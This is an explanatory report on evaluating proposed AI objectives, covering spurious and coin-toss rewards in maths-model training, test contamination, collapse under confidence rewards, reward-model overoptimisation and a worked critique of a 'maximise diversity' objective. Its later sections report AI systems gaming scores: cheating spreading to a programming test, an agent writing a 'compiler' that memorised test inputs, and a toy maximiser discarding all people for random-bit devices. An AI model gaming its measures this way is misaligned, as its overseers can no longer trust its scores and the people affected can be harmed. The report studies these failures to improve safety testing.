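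The same number determines how much to discount a success. Suppose a maze has ten junctions with two branches each, so that a robot guessing at every junction gets through once in 1,024 attempts. If a designer builds one robot and it gets through on its only run, that is 10 bits of evidence against guessing. But suppose the designer tried eight time horizons with each of four sets of features, ran each of the 32 robots once and reported the one that got through. If they were all guessing, the chance of at least one success would be about 32 in 1,024, or 1 in 32, which leaves 5 bits. Trying eight sets of starting beliefs with each combination would make 256 robots and leave only 2 bits. The designer can recover the lost evidence by running the chosen robot again, because a fresh run involves no selection.

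Metoyer's searches show why it matters to retest finalists in fresh runs. The adaptive search's top candidate scored 0.707 during the search but 0.587 when he retested it, and the other two finalists' scores also fell. Selecting candidates with lucky scores would explain these drops, but it may not be the only cause, because the random search's three finalists all scored higher when retested.

The count is an upper limit because many settings may work equally well. Metoyer estimates that only four choices in his search may have mattered: positive weights for pickups and doors, and no refilling of either need. A random candidate gets all four right about one time in 16, so finding one that does supplies about 4 bits, although choosing among 120 candidates could supply up to 6.9. An adaptive search, however, can supply more bits than its number of candidates suggests, because earlier results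 shape later candidates. Ranking ten candidates can supply up to 21.8 bits in a single round, since they have about 3.6 million possible orders.

Choices made before the first trial are harder to count. If Eysenbach and colleagues had immediately thought of using the ant's position and considered no alternatives, the count would be zero, because they would have selected nothing after seeing results. If they had chosen among all possible subsets of the ant's 111 numbers, the count could be 111 bits. Neither figure measures what they knew about navigation. Similarly, choosing a pretrained language model from a list of four counts as only 2 bits, but it brings in everything the model learned from its training text. The count also misses trials that the designer forgot or never reported, and settings copied from earlier papers whose researchers had already discarded the alternatives.

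The number of bits needed to specify a choice also doesn't measure how much the choice matters. Whether to give Metoyer's agents a reset action was a yes-or-no decision, worth at most one bit, but it determined whether they solved every run or one in five.

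## What happens when the reward is removed, reversed or replaced by coin tosses?

Metoyer's reset test changed the environment and kept the reward the same. A comparison run changes only the reward. If the behaviour still appears, the original reward was not necessary for it. Researchers have tried rewards that carry no information, favour the opposite behaviour or are decided by chance. In each case, some agents or language models still did well.

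### Copying an expert without watching one

Imitation learning trains an agent to act like an expert, using recordings of what the expert did. In the adversarial version, a discriminator network looks at each step and estimates the probability *D* that it came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent gets more reward when *D* is higher. Two common forms of the reward are

*r* = −ln(1 − *D*)  and  *r* = ln *D*

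Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the first form is never negative and the second is never positive. The sign matters because the learner counts no reward after an episode ends. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and gives every step a *D* of ½. The first form then gives a reward of 0.69 per step, so the agent learns to stay alive, as it does in Breakout with a reward of 1 per step. The second form gives −0.69 per step, so the agent learns to finish quickly.

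An always-positive reward could therefore teach a walking robot to stay upright if its episode ends when it falls, and an always-negative reward could teach a robot to hurry to its goal, without either robot learning anything from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that the always-negative form can produce good results with no expert recordings. They also say that success with the always-positive form is hard to credit to the learned reward, because the agent can often solve the task as long as every reward is positive.

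The same bias can stop an agent from copying the expert. In their example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for each move from 1 to 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal, and nothing for the step back, which the expert never takes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth 1.78 and the detour 2.44.

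A third form, ln *D* − ln(1 − *D*), can be positive or negative. But early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so the rewards are mostly negative (about −2.2 per step if *D* is 0.1), and agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by treating the time after an episode as a separate state, whose reward the discriminator also learns. Ending the episode then earns a high reward only if the expert's recordings end in the same way.

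### Seeking surprise and avoiding it

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents for avoiding surprise. The agent keeps a simple statistical model of the states it has seen in the current episode, and its reward for reaching state *s* is

*r* = log *p*(*s*)

where *p*(*s*) is the probability the model gives to that state, so the reward is surprise with its sign reversed. The model updates after every step, so the agent can also gain by making a new situation familiar. In the researchers' illustration, a robot builds a shelter. The inside of the shelter is unfamiliar at first, but it then changes much less than the weather outside.

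With this reward alone, agents learned to play Tetris, avoid fireballs in the shooting game Doom and keep a simulated human figure from falling off a cliff. In a maze with pursuing enemies, an agent learned to go through doors that appeared in different places each time, accepting some surprise early on to reach a room the enemies could not enter. In the Tetris and Doom experiments, the researchers used the same learning algorithm with four rewards: surprise avoidance, prediction-error curiosity, random network distillation and the true task reward. Adding surprise avoidance to the task reward sped up learning substantially more than adding a reward for novelty.

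These results are compatible with the success of curious agents in Super Mario Bros. because surprises arise differently there than in Tetris. In Mario, little new happens until the player moves forward, whereas in Tetris, pieces keep falling and fill the board unless the player arranges them well. Berseth and colleagues call environments like Mario's stable and those like Tetris unstable. An agent that seeks novelty can find it in an unstable environment by watching things change, and an agent that avoids surprise can succeed in a stable one by doing nothing, like the agent in the dark room.

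So neither seeking surprise nor avoiding it makes an agent play well in every environment. Each reward can work in a suitable class of environments, so anyone who recommends one has to say which class they mean. The two rewards are not exact opposites, because prediction-error curiosity depends on how well the agent predicts the next step, while surprise avoidance depends on how often it has been in similar states. A ball that follows a complicated but fully predictable path gives the agent little of either reward.

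How the experiment treated death also matters, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. If losing at Tetris had ended the episode, the agent could have gained by losing quickly. The researchers counted deaths per episode, which means play continued after each one.

Berseth and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of environment apart by comparing how varied an agent's states are when it avoids surprise, acts at random and seeks novelty. In a stable environment, random actions produce only slightly more variety than avoiding surprise does, while seeking novelty produces much more. A designer could use such a measurement to switch an agent between the rewards for avoiding surprise and seeking novelty. The switching rule would then be part of the objective, and the designer would need to compare it with each reward on its own.

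### Coin tosses for a mathematics model

Developers often train language models to do mathematics by having the model write several answers to each problem and checking the final results automatically. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then compares each answer with the others in its group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

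If two of four answers are correct, those two get an *A* of +1 and the other two get −1. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write answers like the others.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with several different rewards and kept the rest of the training the same. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. The table shows how much its score rose under each reward.

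| An answer gets a reward of 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts anything in the answer box | 13.8 |
| Never | 0 |

The last row shows that coin-toss rewards still affect the model. If every answer gets the same reward, *A* is zero and the model doesn't change, whereas coin tosses change it in a random direction at every step. Someone who compared correct rewards only with a constant reward would have credited all 29.1 points to correctness.

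Random and deliberately wrong rewards nearly always failed to help models outside the Qwen family. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little or got worse. The two OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards.

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with coin tosses raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

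Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by encouraging the habit directly. Making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of a Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also helped the Qwen mathematics models and did little for the other models. This is strong evidence that much of the gain came from a habit the model had before training. The habit doesn't account for all of the gain, because rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score when the researchers gave no reward to answers with code.

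### Why would a coin toss favour good habits?

On average, a coin toss pushes the model equally towards good and bad answers. In the current version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much a single update can change the probability of each token. With the usual limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Random updates could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write. When the researchers turned clipping off in three ways, coin tosses gave no reliable improvement, though some runs improved by chance.

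Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same main settings and got different results. Runs without clipping often improved, and some with clipping got worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the learning signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that clipping makes the model's answers less varied but does not explain the better scores. Both groups found that these runs vary widely, so both results are hard to interpret from a few runs.

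A second explanation is that Qwen had seen the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue it.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: completes the problem word for word | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gives the correct answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Newer test: completes the problem word for word | 0% | 0% |
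| Newer test: gives the correct answer | 2% | 1% |

A model cannot work out an answer from a problem it has not finished reading, so this is very good evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its score, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly lowered it. Shao and colleagues also found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on a 2025 competition whose questions were newer than all the models' training text, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

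*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of memorisation inside Qwen. As the researchers trained Qwen on wrong answers, it became better at predicting the correct answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the text of the problems and answers as a whole. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. The researchers traced the effect in Qwen to a few of its middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting particular parts of those layers.

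The prompt format also contributed. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores much lower when the question comes in the standard chat format, which the model had not seen in its earlier training. Much of its apparent improvement came from getting used to this format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of better reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no extra training.

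Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards. Without clipping, however, it collapsed at around step 150. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may also have seen the test, did not make similar gains. These results count against memorisation as the whole explanation, but the evidence is weakened because Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama model and its teacher showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

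Their theory also helps to explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they improve. If 14 of a strong model's 16 answers are correct, correct rewards would give those 14 answers a total push of 1.75 (the sum of each reward minus the group average). Random rewards reduce that push by 1.75 on average, so the average push towards correct answers is zero, as it is for a weak model.

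### What random rewards reveal about a model

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the explanation has to include what the model is able to learn. They took two versions of an OLMo model, one saved at the end of general training and the other soon afterwards, when its developers had begun to add more task-focused text. They trained both on the same written answers with the same random rewards, then tested them on newly generated school mathematics problems. Each row covers 16 runs.

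| Who wrote the answers | Which version learned | Score before | Average gain, in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

In each pair, both versions learned from the same accidental rewards, so the quality of the answers cannot explain why the later version gained more. Memorised answers cannot explain the gains either, because the test problems were new.

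The researchers also trained a slightly later version on prompts in which random tokens replaced the problem. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. The instruction apparently led the model to write in a mathematical style, which some of the random updates then strengthened.

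Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to find out what a model could do with further training. Early in its general training, the OLMo model barely improved even with correct rewards. Later it improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Once it had begun training on task-focused text, some runs with random rewards also reached high scores.

They prove that the random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. However, choosing the best of 32 runs by test score uses the correct answers, so the average scores are a fairer guide to what random rewards do. These averages are far lower than the best scores. For instance, with answers from the earlier version, the later version gained 66.5 points in its best run but only 4.5 on average.

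Large gains from coin tosses are also unusual. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards. They describe random errors with

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers rejected)

On the scale *J*, a perfect checker scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. One analysis predicts that a model learns at a rate proportional to *J* when *J* is positive, drifts randomly at 0 and collapses when *J* is negative. Another study reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a *J* of 0.2. A general-purpose Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached without errors. It learned nothing when the rewards for 50% of questions were reversed.

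Most plausibly, random updates sometimes bring out abilities a model already has. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, these included recalling answers, writing in the style of code and handling the chat format. Researchers still disagree about why random updates favour these abilities in some models, and clipping is no longer a sufficient explanation.

### Confidence as the objective

If a model can improve without learning which answers are correct, its own confidence might serve as the reward. In 2025 several groups proposed this as a single-principle objective for reasoning. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens, its value at one step is

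−log₂ *V* − (1/*V*) Σ log₂ *p*

with the sum running over every token's probability *p*. The reward is the average over the whole answer. An entropy reward is the average of −*H*, where *H* is the Shannon entropy of the same probabilities. For a vocabulary of just four tokens, the two measures are as follows.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty, in bits | Entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|
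| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.62 | 1.36 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.99 | 0.24 |

Neither formula takes into account whether the answer is correct. Wu and colleagues recount that the early papers still reported large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sometimes matching or exceeding those from training with correct answers. These gains are weak evidence that confidence is a good objective, because rewarding the same model by coin toss also improves its score on a test it had partly memorised.

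He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what such rewards do. Their main proof concerns a related reward that pays 1 for agreeing with the model's own most common answer, and they extend the analysis to confidence rewards. If the most common answer has probability *p*, the policy that maximises the reward, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy, gives it

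*p*′ = *p* *e*^(1/β) / (*p* *e*^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model gives one answer 40% of the time and another 35% of the time, and β is 1. Applying the formula three times raises the first answer to 64%, 83% and then 93%, while the second falls to 4%. If the first answer is correct, the model has become much more reliable. If the second one is, the model has almost stopped giving the correct answer. Actual training moves only part of the way at each update, but He and colleagues prove that it ends in the same place if the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely.

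They call this sharpening, because it strengthens whatever the model already favours. To see how often sharpening corrects a mistake, they trained a small Qwen model with an entropy reward on 25 problems, one at a time. On 22 problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong. It changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

### When training on confidence collapses

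He and colleagues then trained the same model on about 17,000 problems. On three mathematics tests, rewarding the model for agreeing with its own most common answer at first worked as well as rewarding it for correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tuned four settings for each of five such rewards, and nearly every combination eventually failed this way. Their most stable run lasted about 1,000 steps.

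The rewards failed in different ways, which follow from their formulas:

- One reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so it favours short answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 give 0.35, but a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.95 give 0.006. The model began to write answers that were too brief.
- The entropy rewards take an average over the answer, so a model can improve its score by adding text that is easy to predict. It began to repeat itself.
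- Self-certainty and agreement with the most common answer declined more slowly.

The amount of training data also mattered. The model stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. suggest that training on few problems changes only the model's answers to those problems and leaves its general behaviour mostly intact. In one experiment, they chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong. Training strengthened the wrong answers, yet scores on two other tests went up. Higher scores on other problems are therefore not evidence that the reward favoured correct answers on the training problems.

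The time before collapse depends on the model. He et al. recorded the step at which the reward almost completely stopped matching the correct one, which ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with correct rewards, so they propose measuring the time before collapse as a low-compute way to choose which models to train. They say this method needs no answer key, although their definition of collapse compares the reward with the correct one.

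A reward for passing a check worked better. In a number puzzle called Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to do but easy to check. The model judged its own solutions, and its accuracy kept improving without the collapse that the confidence rewards had produced. Its judgements became less accurate at around step 200, then recovered. This is an early result on one simple puzzle, but it suggests that the collapse comes more from rewarding confidence than from letting a model supply its own reward.

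### The same reward in another model

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 7.7 points more from training with correct rewards than from training with coin tosses, but this difference may considerably understate what the correct rewards taught it. The model relied more and more on writing code when trained with coin tosses, whereas with correct rewards it first wrote more code and then less, as it became better at solving problems in words.

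The results also depend on the model and the test. For OLMo, only correct rewards helped much on MATH-500. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, almost any reward that varied helped on MATH-500, but only correct rewards helped reliably on new arithmetic problems. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends testing new methods on several families of models and including runs with meaningless rewards.

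The same is true of simpler agents. If every episode lasts a fixed number of steps, an always-positive imitation reward gives no bonus for survival, and an agent may need the expert's recordings to learn anything. But if a fall ends the episode, the same agent may learn to stay upright without the recordings. A comparison run in one setting would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the other.

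## Which tests should a new proposal face, and in what order?

Someone who proposes a new single-principle objective can learn a good deal about it before training anything. The nine tests in the table are this report's own synthesis, not a published standard, and they start with those that take the least work. The first four need only paper or a short program, and most of the others need training runs. Any repair changes the objective, so a repaired proposal should go back to the first test.

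| Test | What it detects | What counts against the proposal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the quantity down and rename it | Predictions that rest on the name | Nobody can write the formula, or the argument stops being persuasive without the name | A critic may choose a formula the proposer never meant |
| 2. Define the wanted behaviour independently | Claims that are true by definition | An observer who doesn't know the score can't recognise the behaviour | The definition may omit part of what people want |
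| 3. Search for something that scores higher without the behaviour | Unforeseen maxima | One feasible alternative scores higher | A search that finds nothing may only have lacked imagination |
| 4. Compute the exact maximum in a small world | Mistakes in informal reasoning | Some top-scoring policy lacks the behaviour | The small world may omit something the proposal relies on |
| 5. Vary the designer's choices | Behaviour that comes from the settings | The behaviour appears only with particular settings | With enough settings, some succeed or fail by chance |
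| 6. Remove, reverse and randomise the reward | Behaviour that doesn't need the objective | The behaviour survives the change | The result may hold for only one model or environment |
| 7. Move to an environment where the reward and the behaviour come apart | Behaviour that the first environment supplied | The agent follows the reward and drops the behaviour | The agent may never meet such an environment, or may not yet have found the new source of reward |
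| 8. Increase optimisation | Behaviour that depends on a weak optimiser | The score keeps rising while the behaviour gets worse | The decline may begin beyond the strongest run |
| 9. Publish the prediction before a final run | Selection of favourable results | The prediction fails | An easy prediction can succeed whether or not the proposal is right |

Pre-registration comes last because the earlier tests show what is worth predicting. The final run has to be new, so results from the first eight tests can't count towards it.

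### The case for diversity

The proposal that an AI maximise the diversity of states in the universe is a good case to try. *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, the LessWrong post that proposes it, pessimistically assumes that people will probably build a maximiser anyway, and looks for the least harmful thing it could maximise. The author worries that an AI devoted to human empowerment would turn everyone into the most far-sighted version of themselves. An AI guided by a model of what people want might also exploit gaps in the model, or change people to suit it.

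Diversity seems to avoid this, because the AI would not have to model anyone's preferences first. The author counts past and future states as well as present ones, and argues that ecosystems produce some states only at their own pace, because no shortcut can compute them sooner. The AI would therefore have to give ecosystems time. It also could not be sure that people's apparently bad choices were bad in the long run, so people would have some freedom.

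The post gives no formula, so as written it fails the first test. One simple formula would be to count bits. Something that can be in *N* distinguishable, equally likely states adds log₂ *N* bits. If we call the total Q, the argument becomes "an AI that maximises Q would care for ecosystems because they produce a lot of Q", and it is no longer obvious that ecosystems produce the most.

For the second test, the post mentions care for ecosystems and tolerance of people's choices, but does not say whether humanity has to survive. A related post with much of the same text, *Open-ended ethics of phenomena (a desiderata with universal morality)*, says that if humanity died tomorrow, a universe that then filled with ecosystems and conscious beings would be better than one of dead matter. Most people would agree, but they would also want to know whether the AI had killed everyone. A clearer target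 is that people now alive stay alive and keep choosing how to live.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a more general way to define failure without mentioning the AI's objective. It judges the outcome by people's own standards, against two reference points. The first is what would have happened if nobody had deployed the AI. The second is a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as one that picks every state of the world at random. If the first is worth 100 and the second 0, a robot that breaks a vase might score 99.9, which is harmful but not catastrophic. An outcome near 0 has undone nearly everything people value. This standard can be too lenient, because if the world was heading for disaster anyway, an AI that let the disaster happen would pass.

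### A budget of 1,000 units

Suppose the AI has 1,000 units of matter and energy. A person costs 100 units and adds 10 bits of variety, or 1,024 distinguishable states. A device that generates a random bit costs 1 unit and adds 1 bit. If the AI keeps *p* people and spends everything else on devices, its score is

10*p* + (1,000 − 100*p*) = 1,000 − 90*p*

Ten people give 100 bits, five people and 500 devices give 550, and 1,000 devices give 1,000. Replacing 100 devices with one person lowers the score by 90 bits, so the highest-scoring option has no people. This settles the third and fourth tests for this formula and this small world.

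The costs are invented, but the result depends only on which option gives more variety per unit. Each person would have to add more than 100 bits to beat the devices. In practice, an ordinary computer chip can produce random bits far faster than a person can speak or type, while using much less power.

The device matters because it would not have been enough to point out that a count of states leaves out love or justice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that reducing a rich goal to one score does not prove that an AI will exploit the score, because a single number can sometimes rank all the options correctly. The critic therefore has to find an option that the score ranks wrongly.

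The obvious repair is a rule that random devices don't count. If people and devices are the only options, the AI then keeps ten people. The formula gives no reason for this rule, since the devices add variety at a tenth of the cost. Someone would add it because random bits are worthless to people, which brings a human value into the objective. The AI may also have options that the rule doesn't cover. For the same budget, machines that paint random pictures, each costing 10 units and adding 5 bits, would give 500 bits, and the designer would need another rule. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that designers can usually patch any failure they know about but can't list every failure in advance.

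The author claims only that diversity is the least harmful objective, so it is fair to compare diversity with the objective it was meant to improve on. An AI that maximised human empowerment, as Cannell proposes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, would get nothing from the devices once nobody was left to control them. It would therefore protect people in this small world, where an AI that maximised diversity would not.

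### Replies the author could make

The author would probably say that the devices are all alike and so not truly diverse. The post says that 1010101010 has fewer "diversity dimensions" than 0123456789, and that a cat is closer to a dog than to a chair. This could be measured exactly by the entropy of the digits, which is 1 bit per digit for the first string and 3.32 for the second. But a long string of random digits also scores about 3.32.

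A stricter version would count each kind of thing only once, so 1,000 identical devices would add a single bit. But the post also treats individuals of one kind as very similar, so a second person would also add little. If the AI could design 1,000 different kinds of device, it would get 1,000 bits from those and only 910 from one person and 900 devices. Whether two devices count as different kinds depends on how someone measures the distance between them. A language model could measure that distance, as in the OMNI framework that the post cites, but the measure would then depend on human ideas about which differences are interesting.

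The post also counts how many different changes something causes in its surroundings. A random bit that nothing responds to causes none. But the AI could connect each device to a small motor and still get 500 bits if each pair took 2 units.

Another possible defence is the post's suggestion that designers add further layers, including the empowerment of others, on top of diversity. The more fundamental layers take priority, however, so an upper layer could choose between two futures that were about equally diverse, but it could not select a future that scored 100 for diversity over one that scored 1,000.

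*Open-ended ethics of phenomena* offers the strongest protection. It aims to prevent a "frantic transformation" of everything in search of new possibilities by giving existing things priority over potential ones and natural rates of change priority over unnatural ones, with more care where there is conscious experience. These priorities are weights rather than absolute rules, so their effect depends on their size. In the example, replacing one person with 100 devices gains 90 bits, so the penalty must exceed 90 bits to prevent it, which is nine times what the person adds to diversity. A designer could protect everyone by setting the penalty at 91 bits, but would then be deciding how much an existing person is worth.

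### Changing the settings, the reward and the world

A designer could make people score better by describing them in more detail. Recording what a person does every minute for a year would add far more than 10 bits. But a device that produces a new bit every second adds 86,400 bits a day. People score higher only if the designer describes them finely and the devices coarsely, and the fifth test checks for this kind of dependence on the designer's choice of description. How Eysenbach and colleagues' simulated ant navigated depended on a similar choice.

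The sixth test usually needs training runs, such as those that rewarded a mathematics model by coin toss, but in this case part of it can be done on paper. If the designer makes the protection of existing people an absolute rule, those people survive even when the goal of diversity is replaced with maximising paperclips, minimising diversity, or maximising a score decided by coin toss. Their survival therefore comes from the rule rather than from the goal of diversity.

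In a hypothetical example of the seventh test, a researcher trains an agent to maximise diversity in a simulated nature reserve where living things are the only source of new states. If the agent tends the animals carefully, the researcher might report that maximising diversity leads to care for ecosystems. The researcher should then add a noise machine, which also produces new states, and train the agent again. If the agent leaves the animals for the machine, it tended them only because the reserve had no better source of new states. Metoyer's added reset action revealed a similar weakness in the reward that won his search.

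### What happens under stronger optimisation

An AI that had not yet thought of the device would spend its 1,000 units on ten people. It would seem friendly to humanity until it got better at pursuing its objective. The eighth test is for this pattern, which researchers have repeatedly found in language models trained on imperfect measures of quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large reward model, a program that scores answers, stand in for human judges. They trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, then chose the answers that an imitator scored highest. The large model's score for those answers first rose and then fell. When they picked the best of *n* answers, it followed the formula

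*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the choice of answers has moved from the starting model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which makes it much more convincing than a formula fitted after all the results were known. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model than picking the best answer does, so the same distance under the two methods does not mean the same amount of optimisation.

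In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), larger models and longer training raised the score that agents were maximising but lowered the one their designers cared about, in some cases suddenly. A series of small training runs could therefore give reassuring results but stop just short of the scale at which the designers' score falls.

Recent results are similar. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using a cheap language model to mark each answer against a checklist. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one both marked answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's mark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's mark climbed to 72%. A fixed bias in the stronger judge cannot explain the divergence, because it would lower all of that judge's marks by the same amount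 and would not make them decline after rising. The stronger judge might still have become less accurate as the style of the answers changed.

Training can also teach a model to cheat in ways that carry over to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), reinforcement learning on a number puzzle raised one model's rate of cheating on a separate programming test from 3% to 17%. He and colleagues studied confidence rewards, which also kept rising as accuracy fell. These rewards more closely resemble single-principle objectives because their formulas contain no human judgement of the answers.

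*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of each feature, then ran hidden tests that combined the features. Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but more capable models lost less on the hidden ones. Greater ability may therefore help an AI do what its users meant, even when more optimisation of a fixed score does not. But no model closed the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and longer searches did not reliably shrink it. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. The gap does not always indicate cheating, because a weak programmer may also fail to make features work together.

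Theory suggests how much a designer would have to tell the AI. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model an AI that learns which answers are good from *M* comparisons and can move only a distance *K* from its starting policy, measured by KL divergence. The best possible improvement grows roughly as

√min(*K*, log *M*)

Increasing the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about 40%. Optimising beyond what the data support could make the answers worse. Under the model, no improvement is possible without comparisons.

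*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable AI that maximises a fixed objective over outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. In its example of an AI that runs an energy grid, describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them because most would turn out to be unattainable. An AI with limited capability can do some good even if its objective contains little information.

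Both models assume that you cannot infer the value of one outcome from the value of another, although Marklund and colleagues also allow for groups of similar outcomes. Someone who proposes diversity as the objective believes that most of what people value shares a single property. The theorems do not refute that belief, but a short formula is unlikely to be safe unless the belief is true.

A prediction for the ninth test should therefore state how strong the optimiser is. A published test of the diversity proposal could include a formula, a simulated world with people and a noise machine, and a prediction that the agent will keep the people alive even when given ten times the original computing power. Without the noise machine, the prediction would be much easier to meet and much less informative.

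### Are small worlds unfair to intelligent agents?

Even if an AI understood what its designers meant, that would not change which outcome scores highest. An AI that maximises the formula would use its intelligence to find devices that need fewer resources. This answers a defender who objects that a world of people and random-bit devices is unsuitable for judging a proposal meant for a superintelligence, because the people in it are merely sources of 10 bits and the AI has no opportunity to understand why anyone would want diversity.

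*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small environments for testing agents and defends such simple worlds as "minimal safety checks". An algorithm that behaves unsafely in them is unlikely to be safe in the real world, where testing is much harder. Failure is good evidence against a proposal, but success is weaker evidence of safety, especially for language models, which might recognise a published test and imitate safe behaviour. For this reason, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests current models on text versions of these environments and tries not to reveal what they are.

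The objection is stronger when the small world omits something the proposal relies on. The budget example treats variety as fixed, whereas the author expects living systems to keep producing new kinds of states. Suppose that each century, people's inventions double the variety each person adds, while a device always adds 1 bit. A person then adds 20 bits after one century and 160 after four, compared with 100 for devices using the same resources. An AI that looked far enough ahead would therefore keep the people.

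That counts in the proposal's favour, and the two sides now need to argue about whether the AI could get the same growth with less matter, because the people are safe only if it cannot. If it could build an equally inventive machine from 50 units of matter, it would replace them. The doubling must also end eventually, because 100 units of matter can be in only so many distinguishable states. A defender who thinks a small world is an unfair test should therefore say what is missing, so that someone can add it and recalculate the maximum.

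The forum post *transparency for generalizing alignment from toy models 1* argues that lessons from small worlds can apply to more powerful systems if researchers can see how the optimisation works. In the budget example, they can see that the AI drops the people because something else produces more variety per unit. It would do the same in a larger world if that were still true.
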